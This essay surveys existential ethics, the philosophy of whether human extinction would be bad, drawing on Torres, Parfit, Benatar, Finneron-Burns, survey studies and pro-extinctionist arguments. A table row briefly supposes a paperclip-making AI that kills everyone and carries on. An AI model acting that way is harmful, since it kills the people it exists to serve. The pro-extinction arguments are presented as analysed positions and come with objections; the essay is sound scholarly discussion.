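# Existential ethics: Émile P. Torres on whether human extinction would be bad

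## What is existential ethics, and what does it mean for humanity to go extinct?

Existential ethics is the study of whether human extinction would be good, bad or neutral, and whether it would be wrong to cause or allow it. The philosopher Émile P. Torres named the field, and explains in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that "existential" refers to existence, not existentialism. Typical questions are whether people alive now owe it to past generations to keep the species going, and whether it would be a tragedy if people who could have lived never did.

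Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, is an American philosopher and intellectual historian. For roughly the first decade of their career, they were a transhumanist and a longtermist. Transhumanists want to use technology to move beyond human biology, and longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority or the top one. Torres later left both movements and became a vocal critic of them, so the field's vocabulary comes from someone who takes a side in its disputes.

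An early public use of the name dates from 2021, when the philosophy news site Daily Nous published Torres's invitation to take a survey, titled *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* The survey had roughly 50 questions on "Existential Ethics", and Torres hoped it would give a snapshot of philosophers' beliefs. One reader of the site pointed out that the statement "a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" could mean either that such a world would be good in itself or that it would be better than a world with people in it. The complaint is fair, since someone can think an empty world is neutral in itself but still worse than a populated one. Another reader objected that many questions called for predictions about the future that nobody is in a position to make.

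Torres then used the name in a doctoral thesis at Leibniz University Hannover and in the book based on it, *Human Extinction*, which Routledge released in July 2023 with a 2024 copyright date. Part 1, "Existential Moods", is a history of the idea that humanity could die out. Part 2, "Existential Ethics", is a history and critique of what philosophers have said about that idea. In 2025 Torres published "On the extinction of humanity" in the journal *Synthese*, as well as the article on health care ethics, which introduces existential ethics to health professionals.

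### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process or event by which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the lasting state that follows, in which humanity no longer exists. The same distinction applies to a person's death: dying takes time and can hurt, while on a secular view nobody experiences being dead.

Torres illustrates the difference with two people who agree that extinction by pandemic would be bad. One is thinking only of the suffering and the about eight billion lives cut short. The other is also thinking of all the people who would never be born, and may regard their absence as by far the worst part. If they talk only about "extinction", they will not notice that they disagree.

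Going Extinct would harm people even if it happened without a single early death, because everyone had freely stopped having children. *La dictadura del futuro* (Mantella, 2026), a Spanish article that takes Torres's book as its guide, describes two kinds of harm. The philosopher Ernest Partridge argued that people need to care about things that will outlast them, so the certainty of approaching extinction would make their lives worse and much of their effort seem pointless. David Benatar, the best-known defender of the view that having children is wrong, drew attention to the last generation, whose members would suffer physically as well as mentally. Both harms fall on people who exist, so both count against Going Extinct, even though the first comes from thinking about Being Extinct.

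The comparison with death is imperfect. Someone who dies young loses the years they would otherwise have had, but when humanity dies out, the people who would have come later never exist, so it is hard to say who has lost anything. Some philosophers conclude that Being Extinct harms no one and so cannot be bad. Others reply that a loss can be bad without being bad *for* anybody, and this disagreement divides the main positions in the field.

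Nearly everyone can accept a weaker claim, which Torres calls the consensus view (the "default view" in the 2023 book): extinction is bad at least insofar as it causes suffering or involuntary early death. This allows that extinction may be bad for other reasons too, and that some benefit might outweigh the harm. Even people who want all life to end can hold this view. In Torres's Truthdig article *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, one such advocate admits that they would hate a cruel extinction but would accept it to end suffering. The article also quotes two people who do not think murder is bad, especially when death is instantaneous. They reject the consensus view, at least about early death, but Torres estimates that their movement has perhaps a few hundred people.

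### Kinds of extinction

In the book, Torres distinguishes at least six kinds of human extinction, five of which bear on the debate. The loosest is demographic extinction, in which everyone disappears but not necessarily forever. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes, writing in the sixth and fifth centuries BC, held that the earth periodically turns to mud, killing all human beings, and that humans later come into being again. Collapse of Industrial Civilization's *The Naked Apocalypse* (2025), a blog essay on the history of the idea, treats Empedocles's cosmic cycles as similar temporary disappearances.

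Most people use "extinction" to mean terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, like the dodo. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), Torres's article for Salon, adds two more demanding kinds. Final extinction occurs if our species disappears forever and leaves no successors, meaning that nothing comes after us and takes our place. Normative extinction occurs if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have. Torres's example is consciousness. Many people would say that a world exactly like ours, with the same conversations, experiments and songs, would contain nothing of value if nobody in it felt anything, and they would say the same of a future that belonged to unconscious machines. There is also phyletic extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* ends by turning into another species.

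The table applies the three definitions from the Salon article to four cases.

| What happens | Terminal? | Final? | Normative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans perish, and humans later arise again, as Xenophanes believed | No | No | No |
| A war kills everyone and nothing takes our place | Yes | Yes | No |
| People engineer a new, conscious species, and the last *Homo sapiens* then die out | Yes | No | No |
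| An AI built to make paperclips kills everyone and carries on making them | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row looks odd at first because the killer counts as the successor, so its survival keeps the extinction from being final. But for anyone concerned with what comes after us, a worthless successor is no better than none. It is therefore convenient to use "final extinction" for both outcomes, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever and leaves either no successors or no worthy ones.

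These terms have not been used consistently. In 2021, when a Daily Nous reader raised the question of religion, Torres replied that most of the survey concerned "terminal extinction" and defined it to include the absence of successors. Torres's later articles reserve that condition for final extinction. Mantella distinguishes only two kinds of extinction, the end of a species and the end of whatever properties we consider important. In Mantella's account, the second can happen while the species lives on, as in the film *Planet of the Apes*. Under the Salon definition, that would not be normative extinction, because nothing has replaced *Homo sapiens*.

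### What counts as humanity

People also disagree about what counts as humanity. The narrow definition includes only *Homo sapiens*, while the broad definition also includes certain successors, possibly artificial ones. Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to spread concern about existential risk, defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, would include any new kinds of moral agent we create. Others require a successor to have a moral status comparable to ours. On the broad definition, our species could die out within the century without human extinction occurring, if it left such successors. Two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction even though one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would be glad to see something better replace it.

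The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that what we take humanity to be depends on what we value in it. She starts with the dictionary definition, all living human beings, and looks for cases it gets wrong. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In the third, every human being leads a wretched life. *Homo sapiens* survives in all three, but she expects most people to feel that humanity has ended, or at least that what they wanted to save is gone.

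Finneron-Burns also responds to Johann Frick, who holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake but that cherishing a thing does not commit us to wanting more of it. She agrees that this is true of the Great Sphinx of Giza, but points out that human beings die. She compares humanity to a forest. Someone who loves a forest doesn't have to plant a second one, but without new trees the first will disappear. If humanity is simply the people in it, preserving it means creating at least some new people, though how many is unclear.

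Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She rejects defining it by those capacities alone, because a machine that had them could then carry humanity on after the last person died. To explain why the bodies matter, she borrows a distinction from Bernard Williams. From the point of view of the cosmos, it may make no difference who has these capacities, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. By her definition, a future with brilliant machines but no people is no better than extinction.

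A drawback of her definition is that it implies that billions of people living in misery would no longer amount to humanity. It seems more natural to say that humanity had survived but lost much of what made it worth preserving. She considers that alternative when she discusses Frick, and it would preserve most of what she wants. Her definition also creates a problem for Torres's distinction between process and state. The argument that Being Extinct is harmless because no one is there to be harmed works only if extinction leaves no one behind, but if humanity can end while human beings live on, there are people left to suffer the aftermath.

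### Why the question came late

For most of Western history, Torres argues, hardly anyone discussed the ethics of human extinction because hardly anyone thought it could happen. One obstacle was the Great Chain of Being, the belief that nature is a complete series of creatures whose completeness reflects God's perfection. On this view, no link could ever go missing, so humans could not go extinct. The belief prevailed for well over a thousand years, until the naturalist Georges Cuvier and others overturned it at the start of the nineteenth century. The other obstacle was the Christian expectation that believers would have eternal life after the end of this world, which meant that humanity would not simply cease to exist. Christianity lost influence among the educated later in the nineteenth century, and people could then take the possibility of extinction seriously.

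Torres divides this history into a succession of "existential moods". A mood is roughly a period's outlook on whether humanity could die out and what might kill it. The chapter titles follow this sequence, moving from the beginnings to the heat death that physicists derived from the laws of thermodynamics, then to "The Invention of Omnicide" (the killing of everyone), and then to "Nature Wants to Kill Us".

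Another historian, Thomas Moynihan, tells a similar story with a different emphasis. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, Moynihan argues that the idea of human extinction did not and could not exist until a few centuries ago because people believed in the principle of plenitude, according to which the cosmos is always as full of worth as it can be. They could imagine humanity dying out, but they assumed that the same species, or something just as valuable, would eventually return. Much of the apparent conflict with Torres's book, which starts its history among the Presocratics, disappears once the kinds of extinction are distinguished. Xenophanes had the idea of demographic extinction, but the idea of terminal extinction, from which nobody returns, came much later. Maheshwari, reviewing Moynihan's *X-Risk*, picks out a step that fits this reading, Louis Dollo's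 law of irreversibility, which says that organisms never go back to an earlier state, even in identical conditions. After Dollo, someone could believe in a bountiful universe and still accept that humanity, once extinct, would not return.

*Elites Against Extinction*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, objects that Moynihan presents the discovery of extinction as a triumph of Enlightenment reason and never mentions eugenics in 424 pages. That objection concerns the politics of his account but does not affect the point about plenitude.

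Torres's explanation works well for the centuries before Cuvier and less well for the period since. By 1900 an educated European could believe in human extinction, so disbelief cannot explain why the systematic exploration of alternatives to the longtermist view began, according to Torres, only in about 2015. Finneron-Burns is unsure whether philosophers found the badness of extinction too obvious to discuss or just did not think about it much.

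### How new is the field?

Philosophers were writing about the ethics of human extinction before it was called existential ethics. Torres's book devotes a chapter to "Early Ruminations" and another to the postwar era. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen traces one line of argument, about the number of good lives still to come, back to papers by Gregory Kavka and Richard Sikora in 1978. James Lenman published "On Becoming Extinct" in 2002. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people value now depends on their confidence that others will live after them, and Frick's "On the Survival of Humanity" appeared in 2017. Torres organized the positions that philosophers had mostly defended one at a time and gave them a shared vocabulary.

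Readers have received the book warmly. Mantella treats it as the main study of the subject in recent years, though he shares Torres's starting point that only effects on actual people make things good or bad. Ian James Kidd calls it "splendid" in Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*. The astronomer Martin Rees and the historian Spencer Weart also praise it, but in endorsements on the publisher's page, which count for less than a review.

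The term "existential ethics" has spread less widely than Torres's book. Finneron-Burns cites Torres but writes of "the ethics of human extinction", and Mantella does not include the term in a list of keywords. Moya's thesis *Human Extinction in the Pessimist Tradition* describes a neighbouring field as "Existential Risk Management", whose practitioners assume that human life is good and try to protect it. The clearest case of adoption is the AMA Journal of Ethics (2025), which titled its August issue "Existential Health Care Ethics" and included Torres among the contributors.

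## Is extinction bad only because of the way it happens?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, or between the 99% war and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was far greater.

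With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the survivors would add another 80 million deaths. If only deaths count, the second loss is 1/99 as bad as the first. Parfit's answer makes sense only if the last deaths also cause some other loss, and he had in mind the loss of all the people who would have lived later.

In *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) had already estimated how many people that might be. He assumed a constant population, lives of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, which he considered typical for a successful species. Ten million years contain 100,000 such lifetimes. With about 5 billion people alive at a time, roughly the population when he wrote, that makes 500 trillion future people. If we add them to the 80 million people killed in the last step, the loss is about 63,000 times as large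 as in the 99% war.

This sum depends on the 80 million survivors recovering. If they dwindled and died out, the 99% war would also end humanity's future, and the last step would again be small. On these figures, Parfit's answer requires a slightly better than even chance of recovery. The sum also counts a life never lived the same as a death. That is much harder to accept, but Sagan's number is so large that the last step would still be worse even if each unlived life counted for only one fifty-thousandth of a death. Someone who expects recovery can resist Parfit's conclusion only by giving unlived lives almost no weight, or none.

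Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, draws the disagreement as a graph, with deaths on the horizontal axis and badness on the vertical. Badness rises in a straight line until everyone is dead. On an equivalence view, it then levels off, because extinction is bad or wrong only insofar as Going Extinct is. On a pro-extinctionist view, it falls. On a further-loss view, it jumps, because Being Extinct is a further source of badness, whatever Going Extinct is like. The height of the jump depends on what the view's holders think humanity would lose. A moderate loss might raise the line by a few inches, while the loss Parfit describes would raise it by miles.

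If the line levels off, "extinction" is only a name for the highest possible death toll and differs from other catastrophes in degree, but if the line jumps, extinction differs in kind. In the article on superintelligence, Torres identifies as an equivalence theorist and writes that the difference is only one of degree. The abstract of Torres's article in the AMA Journal of Ethics is a poor guide to this position, because it lists as a key concept of the field that extinction-causing catastrophes are different in kind and not just in degree. The main text of that article attributes this idea to Parfit and gives the opposing view beside it.

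### How people answer Parfit's question

Parfit's guess about public opinion was right, though the answers change a good deal with the wording. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave 1,251 British participants one of five versions of his question. In the control version, the outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the outcomes, and those who put them in the expected order (83% of the control group) then judged which difference was greater.

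The other versions replaced people with zebras, replaced death with sterility, reminded participants of the long-term consequences, or said that humanity would have a wonderful future if it survived. The team repeated the study with 855 Americans. They also gave the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the share who judged the step from 80% to 100% to be greater.

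| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

All the increases over the control version among the British and American public were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the US. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. They also found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to choose the last step, which may mean that careful thought favours Parfit. The reminder is weak evidence for this, though, because it directs participants to one consideration, and even then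 no more than about half chose the last step.

The control results also don't show that most people are equivalence theorists. In this version of the question, the 80% catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and the last step kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who thought the end of humanity was as bad as four billion extra deaths would still judge the last step less bad than the 80% catastrophe. The utopia results are more informative because, on an equivalence view, the quality of a future that never arrives is irrelevant, yet describing a very good one more than tripled the share of British participants who chose the last step.

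Newer surveys also suggest that many people believe in some further loss. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66% to 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Between 7% and 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even without suffering.

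### The case for equivalence views

The main argument for an equivalence view is that Being Extinct cannot be bad because nobody is left to suffer it. The argument assumes the person-affecting view that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone.

Jan Narveson combined a view of this kind with utilitarianism in 1967. He saw nothing bad in people freely deciding not to have children, even if everyone did so and humanity died out, and concluded that we have no obligation to keep the species going.

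Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reached a similar result without utilitarianism. She used T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong, roughly, if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considered four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from existing, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. She concluded that only the last two give anyone grounds to reject a principle that permits extinction, so extinction would not be wrong if it came about without harming anyone against their will.

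A sudden, painless death for everyone is a harder case. Followers of Epicurus think death cannot harm the person who dies, so they may see nothing bad in it. Most people think death does harm its victims, because it takes away good years they would have had. An equivalence theorist can agree, but then can't argue simply that the absence of people is not bad because no one is around to suffer from it, since the victims are not around to suffer their deaths either. The theorist has to argue instead that harm requires a person who exists at some time and loses something, which excludes people who never exist.

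Parfit's non-identity problem challenges the person-affecting view. Suppose a government uses up natural resources, and in 200 years life is much worse than it could have been, though still worth living. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they conceive children. After 200 years, no one alive would have existed under a more careful policy, so the policy has made none of them worse off. The person-affecting view therefore seems to imply that the policy was not bad, which is hard to believe. If person-affecting views are wrong about this case, we have less reason to trust them about extinction.

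Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Others reply that we can harm people by leaving them in a bad condition, even if they would otherwise not have existed. This reply covers miserable lives but not lives that are merely less good than other people's would have been. Some contractualists answer that whoever lives in the depleted world can complain that earlier generations ignored the interests of those who would come after them, and that this complaint does not depend on who they turn out to be.

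This last reply also explains why extinction might be different, since an empty world, unlike a depleted one, has nobody in it who can complain. But if a complaint no longer depends on anyone's identity, why should it depend on anyone's existence? Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that nothing inherent in this kind of contractualism stops its supporters from giving weight to merely possible people. Finneron-Burns therefore needs a further argument for leaving them out.

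She could say that a complaint needs someone to make it. That is reasonable, but it causes trouble for an equivalence theorist. If future people with terrible lives could complain about being created, but people who miss out on good lives could not complain, then every future that includes some terrible lives looks worse than an empty world. The line on Torres's graph would then fall at 100% instead of levelling off. To avoid this, the equivalence theorist has to let good lives offset bad ones without treating the absence of good lives as a loss.

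### Why Going Extinct may be worse than other catastrophes

Equivalence theorists can still regard extinction by catastrophe as the worst thing that could happen. Torres does, partly because of what the 2023 book calls the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis, which holds that Going Extinct may cause kinds of suffering that other disasters do not. In bad times people comfort each other by saying that it's not the end of the world, but in an extinction that would be false. The despair that Partridge and Scheffler expected would be part of this extra suffering. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), which follows the final generations through a global pandemic, Lionel Verney ends up alone in the world and crushingly lonely. Even Benatar, who opposes procreation, allows that the last generation's lives might be so miserable that people could be justified in having some children to make the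 decline more gradual.

If the thesis is right, the line on the graph should get steeper as it approaches 100%, but it need not jump there, because the extra suffering depends on what people believe. A false alarm would cause the same despair, and an instantaneous extinction that nobody saw coming would cause none. People would despair partly because they thought the end of humanity was a terrible loss. This creates some tension for equivalence theorists, who have to take that suffering seriously while holding that people are mistaken about the loss itself.

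Torres adds that people cannot grasp harm on this scale. The German philosopher Günther Anders argued that we cannot respond properly to it, either intellectually or emotionally. A fourth murder in a killing spree feels far worse than one more death in a war that has already killed 1,984,723 people. Torres suggests breaking up large numbers, for example by writing "100,000 deaths" ten times instead of "a million deaths" once.

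### What else humanity might lose

Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. Extinction seems different because nobody outlives the people who die. Further-loss theorists give several accounts of why that matters.

The most straightforward is the Total View, according to which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing. On this view, losing future lives that would be good on the whole makes the world worse, even if no one is worse off for not existing. Sagan's arithmetic gives an idea of how much worse. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but wrote that a universal refusal to have children "would be the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres thinks Sidgwick was probably the first to state explicitly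 that extinction could be terrible even if nothing about Going Extinct were bad.

The clearest test of the two positions is a case in which everyone chooses not to have children, and both have uncomfortable implications. Sidgwick's implies that billions of people would together commit the worst possible crime, even though each is entitled to remain childless. Narveson's implies that nothing important would have gone wrong.

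Other accounts do not depend on wellbeing. Sagan also mentioned culture, science and the significance of our ancestors' lives, and called extinction "the undoing of the human enterprise". Jonathan Bennett suggested in 1978 that extinction would leave important business unfinished. Examples include a complete scientific theory of the universe and world peace. *Unfinished Business*, a paper in Philosophers' Imprint, develops Bennett's idea as an alternative to counting lost welfare. Taken alone, the idea gives humanity a reason to continue only until the work is done.

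Scheffler thinks that valuing something partly means wanting it to continue. Friendship, singing and jokes would all end with humanity, so people who value them would be dismayed by extinction. But this doesn't yet show that a world without anyone to miss them would be bad. Scheffler also thinks that humanity has value in itself, apart from our attachments, and that this gives us reason to keep the chain of generations going.

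Toby Ord discusses the argument from cosmic significance, which is that human beings may be the only moral agents who will ever exist. If so, extinction would leave the universe without any being that can do something because it is right. The argument is much weaker if there are moral agents elsewhere. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas expressed a related view as a duty. He argued that morality exists in the physical world only as long as human beings do, because they can take responsibility for their actions, and that we must not destroy the possibility of such life. His argument doesn't depend on Sagan's 500 trillion people, because a small, lasting community would be enough to preserve moral agency.

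Anders thought extinction would also affect the dead. In his view, people live on for a while in the memories of others, and if no one were left to remember them, they would die a "second death", as though they had never lived. But nearly everyone who has ever lived has already died this second death, since nobody remembers them. Fanciullo (2024) reports in *Why prevent human extinction?* that Beard and Kaczmarek think extinction would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for future generations, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. Their proposal avoids the problem with Anders's view, since a sacrifice can be worthwhile even if nobody remembers who made it.

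These appeals to the dead are awkward for equivalence theorists because the dead are people who could be worse off because humanity no longer exists. Someone who thinks a painless death harms its victim cannot dismiss these appeals just because the dead feel nothing.

Fanciullo objects to every view on which humanity's survival has some value beyond the welfare of future people, including those of Scheffler, Johann Frick, and Beard and Kaczmarek. He imagines a future in which all lives are barely worth living, which is presumably better than extinction, and one in which all lives are barely not worth living, which is presumably worse. We can get from one to the other by changing one life at a time, so at some point survival must stop being better than extinction. If only welfare counts, that happens when the total reaches zero. If humanity's existence has value of its own, it happens somewhere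 below zero, and these views have to say where.

Suppose there are 1,000 future lives, each worth either plus one or minus one. If humanity's existence is worth 100 on the same scale, survival is exactly as good as extinction when 450 lives are good and 550 are bad. If it is worth 200, the figures are 400 and 600. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose between such values. Defenders of this extra value could say that it counts only while total welfare is not negative, but then it does little more than break ties. They could also say that humanity's value and individual welfare are too different to compare exactly, just as we cannot say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. But they would still need to say where survival becomes definitely worse than extinction.

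This is a real difficulty, but anyone who values more than one thing faces it. People who value both justice and prosperity can't say exactly how much prosperity would make up for a given injustice, yet few of them conclude that only prosperity matters. Fanciullo's objection also doesn't support equivalence theorists. He prefers the view that we should prevent extinction because of the welfare of future lives, and on that view Being Extinct is a further loss whenever those lives would have been good on the whole.

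## Could it be better if humanity no longer existed, and is that what Torres thinks?

If future lives would be bad on the whole, an empty world might be an improvement. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. This view compares two states and does not by itself justify any way of getting from one to the other. Similarly, someone can think a country would be better off without its king and still oppose assassinating him.

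Most pro-extinctionists oppose killing. Benatar accepts only a dying-extinction, in which people stop having children and humanity gradually dies out, as opposed to a killing-extinction, which is roughly an involuntary one. Some people have advocated mass killing, but Torres finds very few of them among the view's defenders. A dying-extinction would not require everyone to remain childless. If fertility stayed below the replacement rate, the population would eventually fall below the minimum needed to sustain itself, which Torres puts somewhere between 150 and 40,000 people.

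One outcome can be better than another without being good. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, whom Torres quotes, calls an empty world the best possible one but would not call it good. He thinks nothing has positive value, so no world can be better than one with nothing bad in it. Benatar apparently goes further and considers an empty world good.

Pro-extinctionism also differs from antinatalism, which Häyry and Sukenick define as the view that reproduction has negative value (*Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, 2024). A person could think it wrong to create children, because children cannot consent to being created, and still regard a world without people as a loss.

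### The pessimists

Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher who inspired much of this tradition, thought that people are always either in need or bored. In his view, satisfying a desire only removes a lack, and boredom soon follows, so life contains suffering but nothing of positive value to offset it. He concluded that it would have been better if the earth had remained as lifeless as the moon.

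Schopenhauer never explicitly called for extinction, but two of his successors did. Philipp Mainländer recommended that everyone refuse to have children. Eduard von Hartmann thought this would be useless, because the rest of the world would carry on and could produce another creature like us. He wanted to end all life in the universe. Since nobody knew how, he urged people to keep developing science and civilization until they found a way. He was therefore a pro-extinctionist who wanted humanity to survive for now.

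The Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe made a biological version of this argument in 1933. Some people at the time believed that the Irish elk had died out because its antlers grew too heavy, and Zapffe thought consciousness had become a similar burden for humans. As Torres recounts in Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction*, Zapffe believed that people avoid panic only by distracting themselves and hiding their fears from each other.

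Schopenhauer's claim that pleasure only relieves a lack is hard to accept, because someone can enjoy a good tune through an open window without having missed it beforehand. Benatar's main argument does not depend on this claim. He accepts that pleasure is good, and bases his argument on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain when nobody exists to feel either.

| | If a person exists | If that person never exists |
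|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad because nobody misses it |

Never existing is clearly better than existing when it comes to pain, and Benatar sees no advantage in existing when it comes to pleasure, since a person who never exists has lost nothing. It follows that any life with some pain in it is worse than never existing. Benatar accepts this even for a life of bliss that contains a single pinprick.

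In support, he points to some common judgements. Most people think we have a duty not to create a child who would be miserable, but no duty to create one who would be happy. Few people grieve that Mars has no happy inhabitants.

Benatar seems to change his standard between the two cells on the right. If the absence of pain can be good even when nobody benefits, the absence of pleasure should be bad even when nobody loses. But if nothing is good or bad unless it makes somebody better or worse off, the absence of pain is not good, only not bad. Benatar replies that we judge absent pain by the interests of the person who would have existed, but that person would have had an interest in pleasure too.

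Another explanation for the common judgements is that our duties not to harm are stricter than our duties to benefit. This explains why we must not create misery but need not create happiness, without implying that an empty world is better. Few people are glad that there is no pain on Mars, just as few regret that there is no happiness there.

### How bad the world is

Empirical pessimists claim that life is bad, but not that it has to be. Torres supports this view with two paragraphs of statistics on suffering that extinction would end. About 735 million people are malnourished, an estimated 50 million live in modern slavery, and about 1.3 million people in the United States alone have survived torture.

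The figures show how much suffering there is, but not that it outweighs everything else, because Torres gives no comparable figures for happiness. The statistics on deaths even count partly in life's favour, because if cancer harms people by taking good years from them, those people had good years ahead.

A reviewer of Torres's article objected that we can still speak of progress if people are doing better overall and more of them are well off, even if the number who suffer is also growing. Torres was sceptical, saying that suffering counts for more than happiness, but added, "I could be wrong".

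They could both be right. Suppose a population grows from 1 billion to 8 billion, with the number of badly off people rising from 500 million to 1 billion and the number of well-off people rising from 500 million to 7 billion. If one badly off person counts for as much as five well-off people, the balance goes from minus 2 billion to plus 2 billion. If one counts for as much as ten, it goes from minus 4.5 billion to minus 3 billion, so the world has made progress but is still worse than an empty one.

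Torres also doubts that progress will continue. In the Truthdig essay, Torres expects climate change to have effects for 10,000 years and warns that oppressive governments might use life-extending technology to torture people for centuries. But better technology could also relieve a great deal of suffering, so advances in technology make the future harder to predict but don't show that it will be worse.

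In a 2021 article for the New Statesman, Roger Crisp, a moral philosopher at Oxford, made an argument that doesn't require a full count. He imagined an asteroid on course to kill everyone. He argued that we may underestimate extreme agony, and that it is not unreasonable to think no amount of happiness could make up for an hour of torture. If so, and if the future will include such agony, it would be best for the asteroid to hit. Crisp claimed only that extinction might be good.

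One difficulty is where to draw the line. Happiness can surely make up for a pinprick, and we can get from an hour of torture to a pinprick by repeatedly making the pain slightly milder or shorter. At some point, a tiny reduction would have to turn a pain that no happiness can outweigh into one that some happiness can. People also seem to accept some risk of agony for ordinary pleasures, as when they drive to a party. Crisp's supporters can answer that the driver takes the risk for her own benefit, whereas if humanity continues, some people will certainly suffer agony while others enjoy the happiness. This reply is strong, and it makes Crisp's argument more troubling than Benatar's, because Crisp's needs only one premise, which many people who have thought about torture will find plausible.

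### The environmental case

Other pro-extinctionists are concerned with what people do to the rest of nature. If other organisms, species and ecosystems have value of their own, they might gain more from our absence than we would lose. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded by the American activist Les U. Knight, asks people to stop having children and rejects any means that would cause suffering or cut lives short. Its motto is "May we live long and die out". Eulogies for Everyone's *The World* (2026) notes that the movement's supporters deny being misanthropes.

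This argument fits badly with the arguments from suffering. Wild animals starve, fall ill and eat each other, so a thriving biosphere without people would still contain enormous suffering. Knight would consider that outcome a success, but von Hartmann would not have.

Even if nature has value of its own, the environmental case also requires that this value outweigh everything good in human life and that people go on doing more harm than good to other species. If people restored forests and deflected an asteroid, the biosphere might be better off than if humanity no longer existed.

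### When the verdict depends on a forecast

Believers in the Total View can also become pro-extinctionists because of their forecasts. Suppose the future contains Sagan's 500 trillion people. If 400 trillion of them have lives worth plus one and 100 trillion have lives worth minus three, the total is plus 100 trillion, and extinction would be a great loss. If the bad lives are worth minus five, the total is minus 100 trillion, and an empty world, with a total of zero, would be better. Someone who revises her forecast this way moves from a further-loss view to a pro-extinctionist one while still accepting the Total View.

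Torres's classification therefore sorts verdicts rather than moral theories. Two people who accept the Total View can reach opposite verdicts because one is more optimistic about the future, and better evidence could in principle settle their dispute. Only a forecast of a future without any pain could change Benatar's verdict. On an equivalence view, forecasts of how good the future will be are irrelevant.

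In *A good exit*, Toby Handfield argues that whether it would be better if humanity no longer existed may change over time. Even theories that value additional happy lives, he points out, should accept that it would be better if a sufficiently wretched population did not exist. Humanity cannot last forever, because the stars will eventually go out, so avoiding extinction only ever delays it. Handfield expects that impartial reasons will ultimately favour hastening the end, but that the last generations will still have strong reasons of their own to go on, because extinction would cut their projects short. If he is right, a person could want humanity to survive for the next million years and still be a pro-extinctionist about the time after that.

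An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, raises the possibility that aliens exist and would use the resources we leave behind, in which case our extinction might not reduce the number of births in the universe.

### Does anything rule out killing?

Most pro-extinctionists accept the consensus view, so they count the suffering and early deaths against killing everyone. But someone who judges acts only by adding up good and bad has to weigh those harms against the suffering that extinction would prevent. Sagan's estimate of the number of future people is 62,500 times the number alive now, so on this reasoning, preventing even slightly bad future lives could outweigh the deaths.

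The philosopher R. N. Smart raised a similar problem in 1958 as an objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that our only duty is to minimize suffering. He imagined a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Negative utilitarianism seems to require the ruler to do it, and Smart thought that was a reason to reject the theory.

Negative utilitarians can reply that in the real world any attempt to end humanity would probably fail and leave the survivors in misery. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* mentions that people who want to reduce suffering may even think it bad to act in ways that lead others to try. These are good reasons, but they depend on circumstances that Smart designed his example to exclude.

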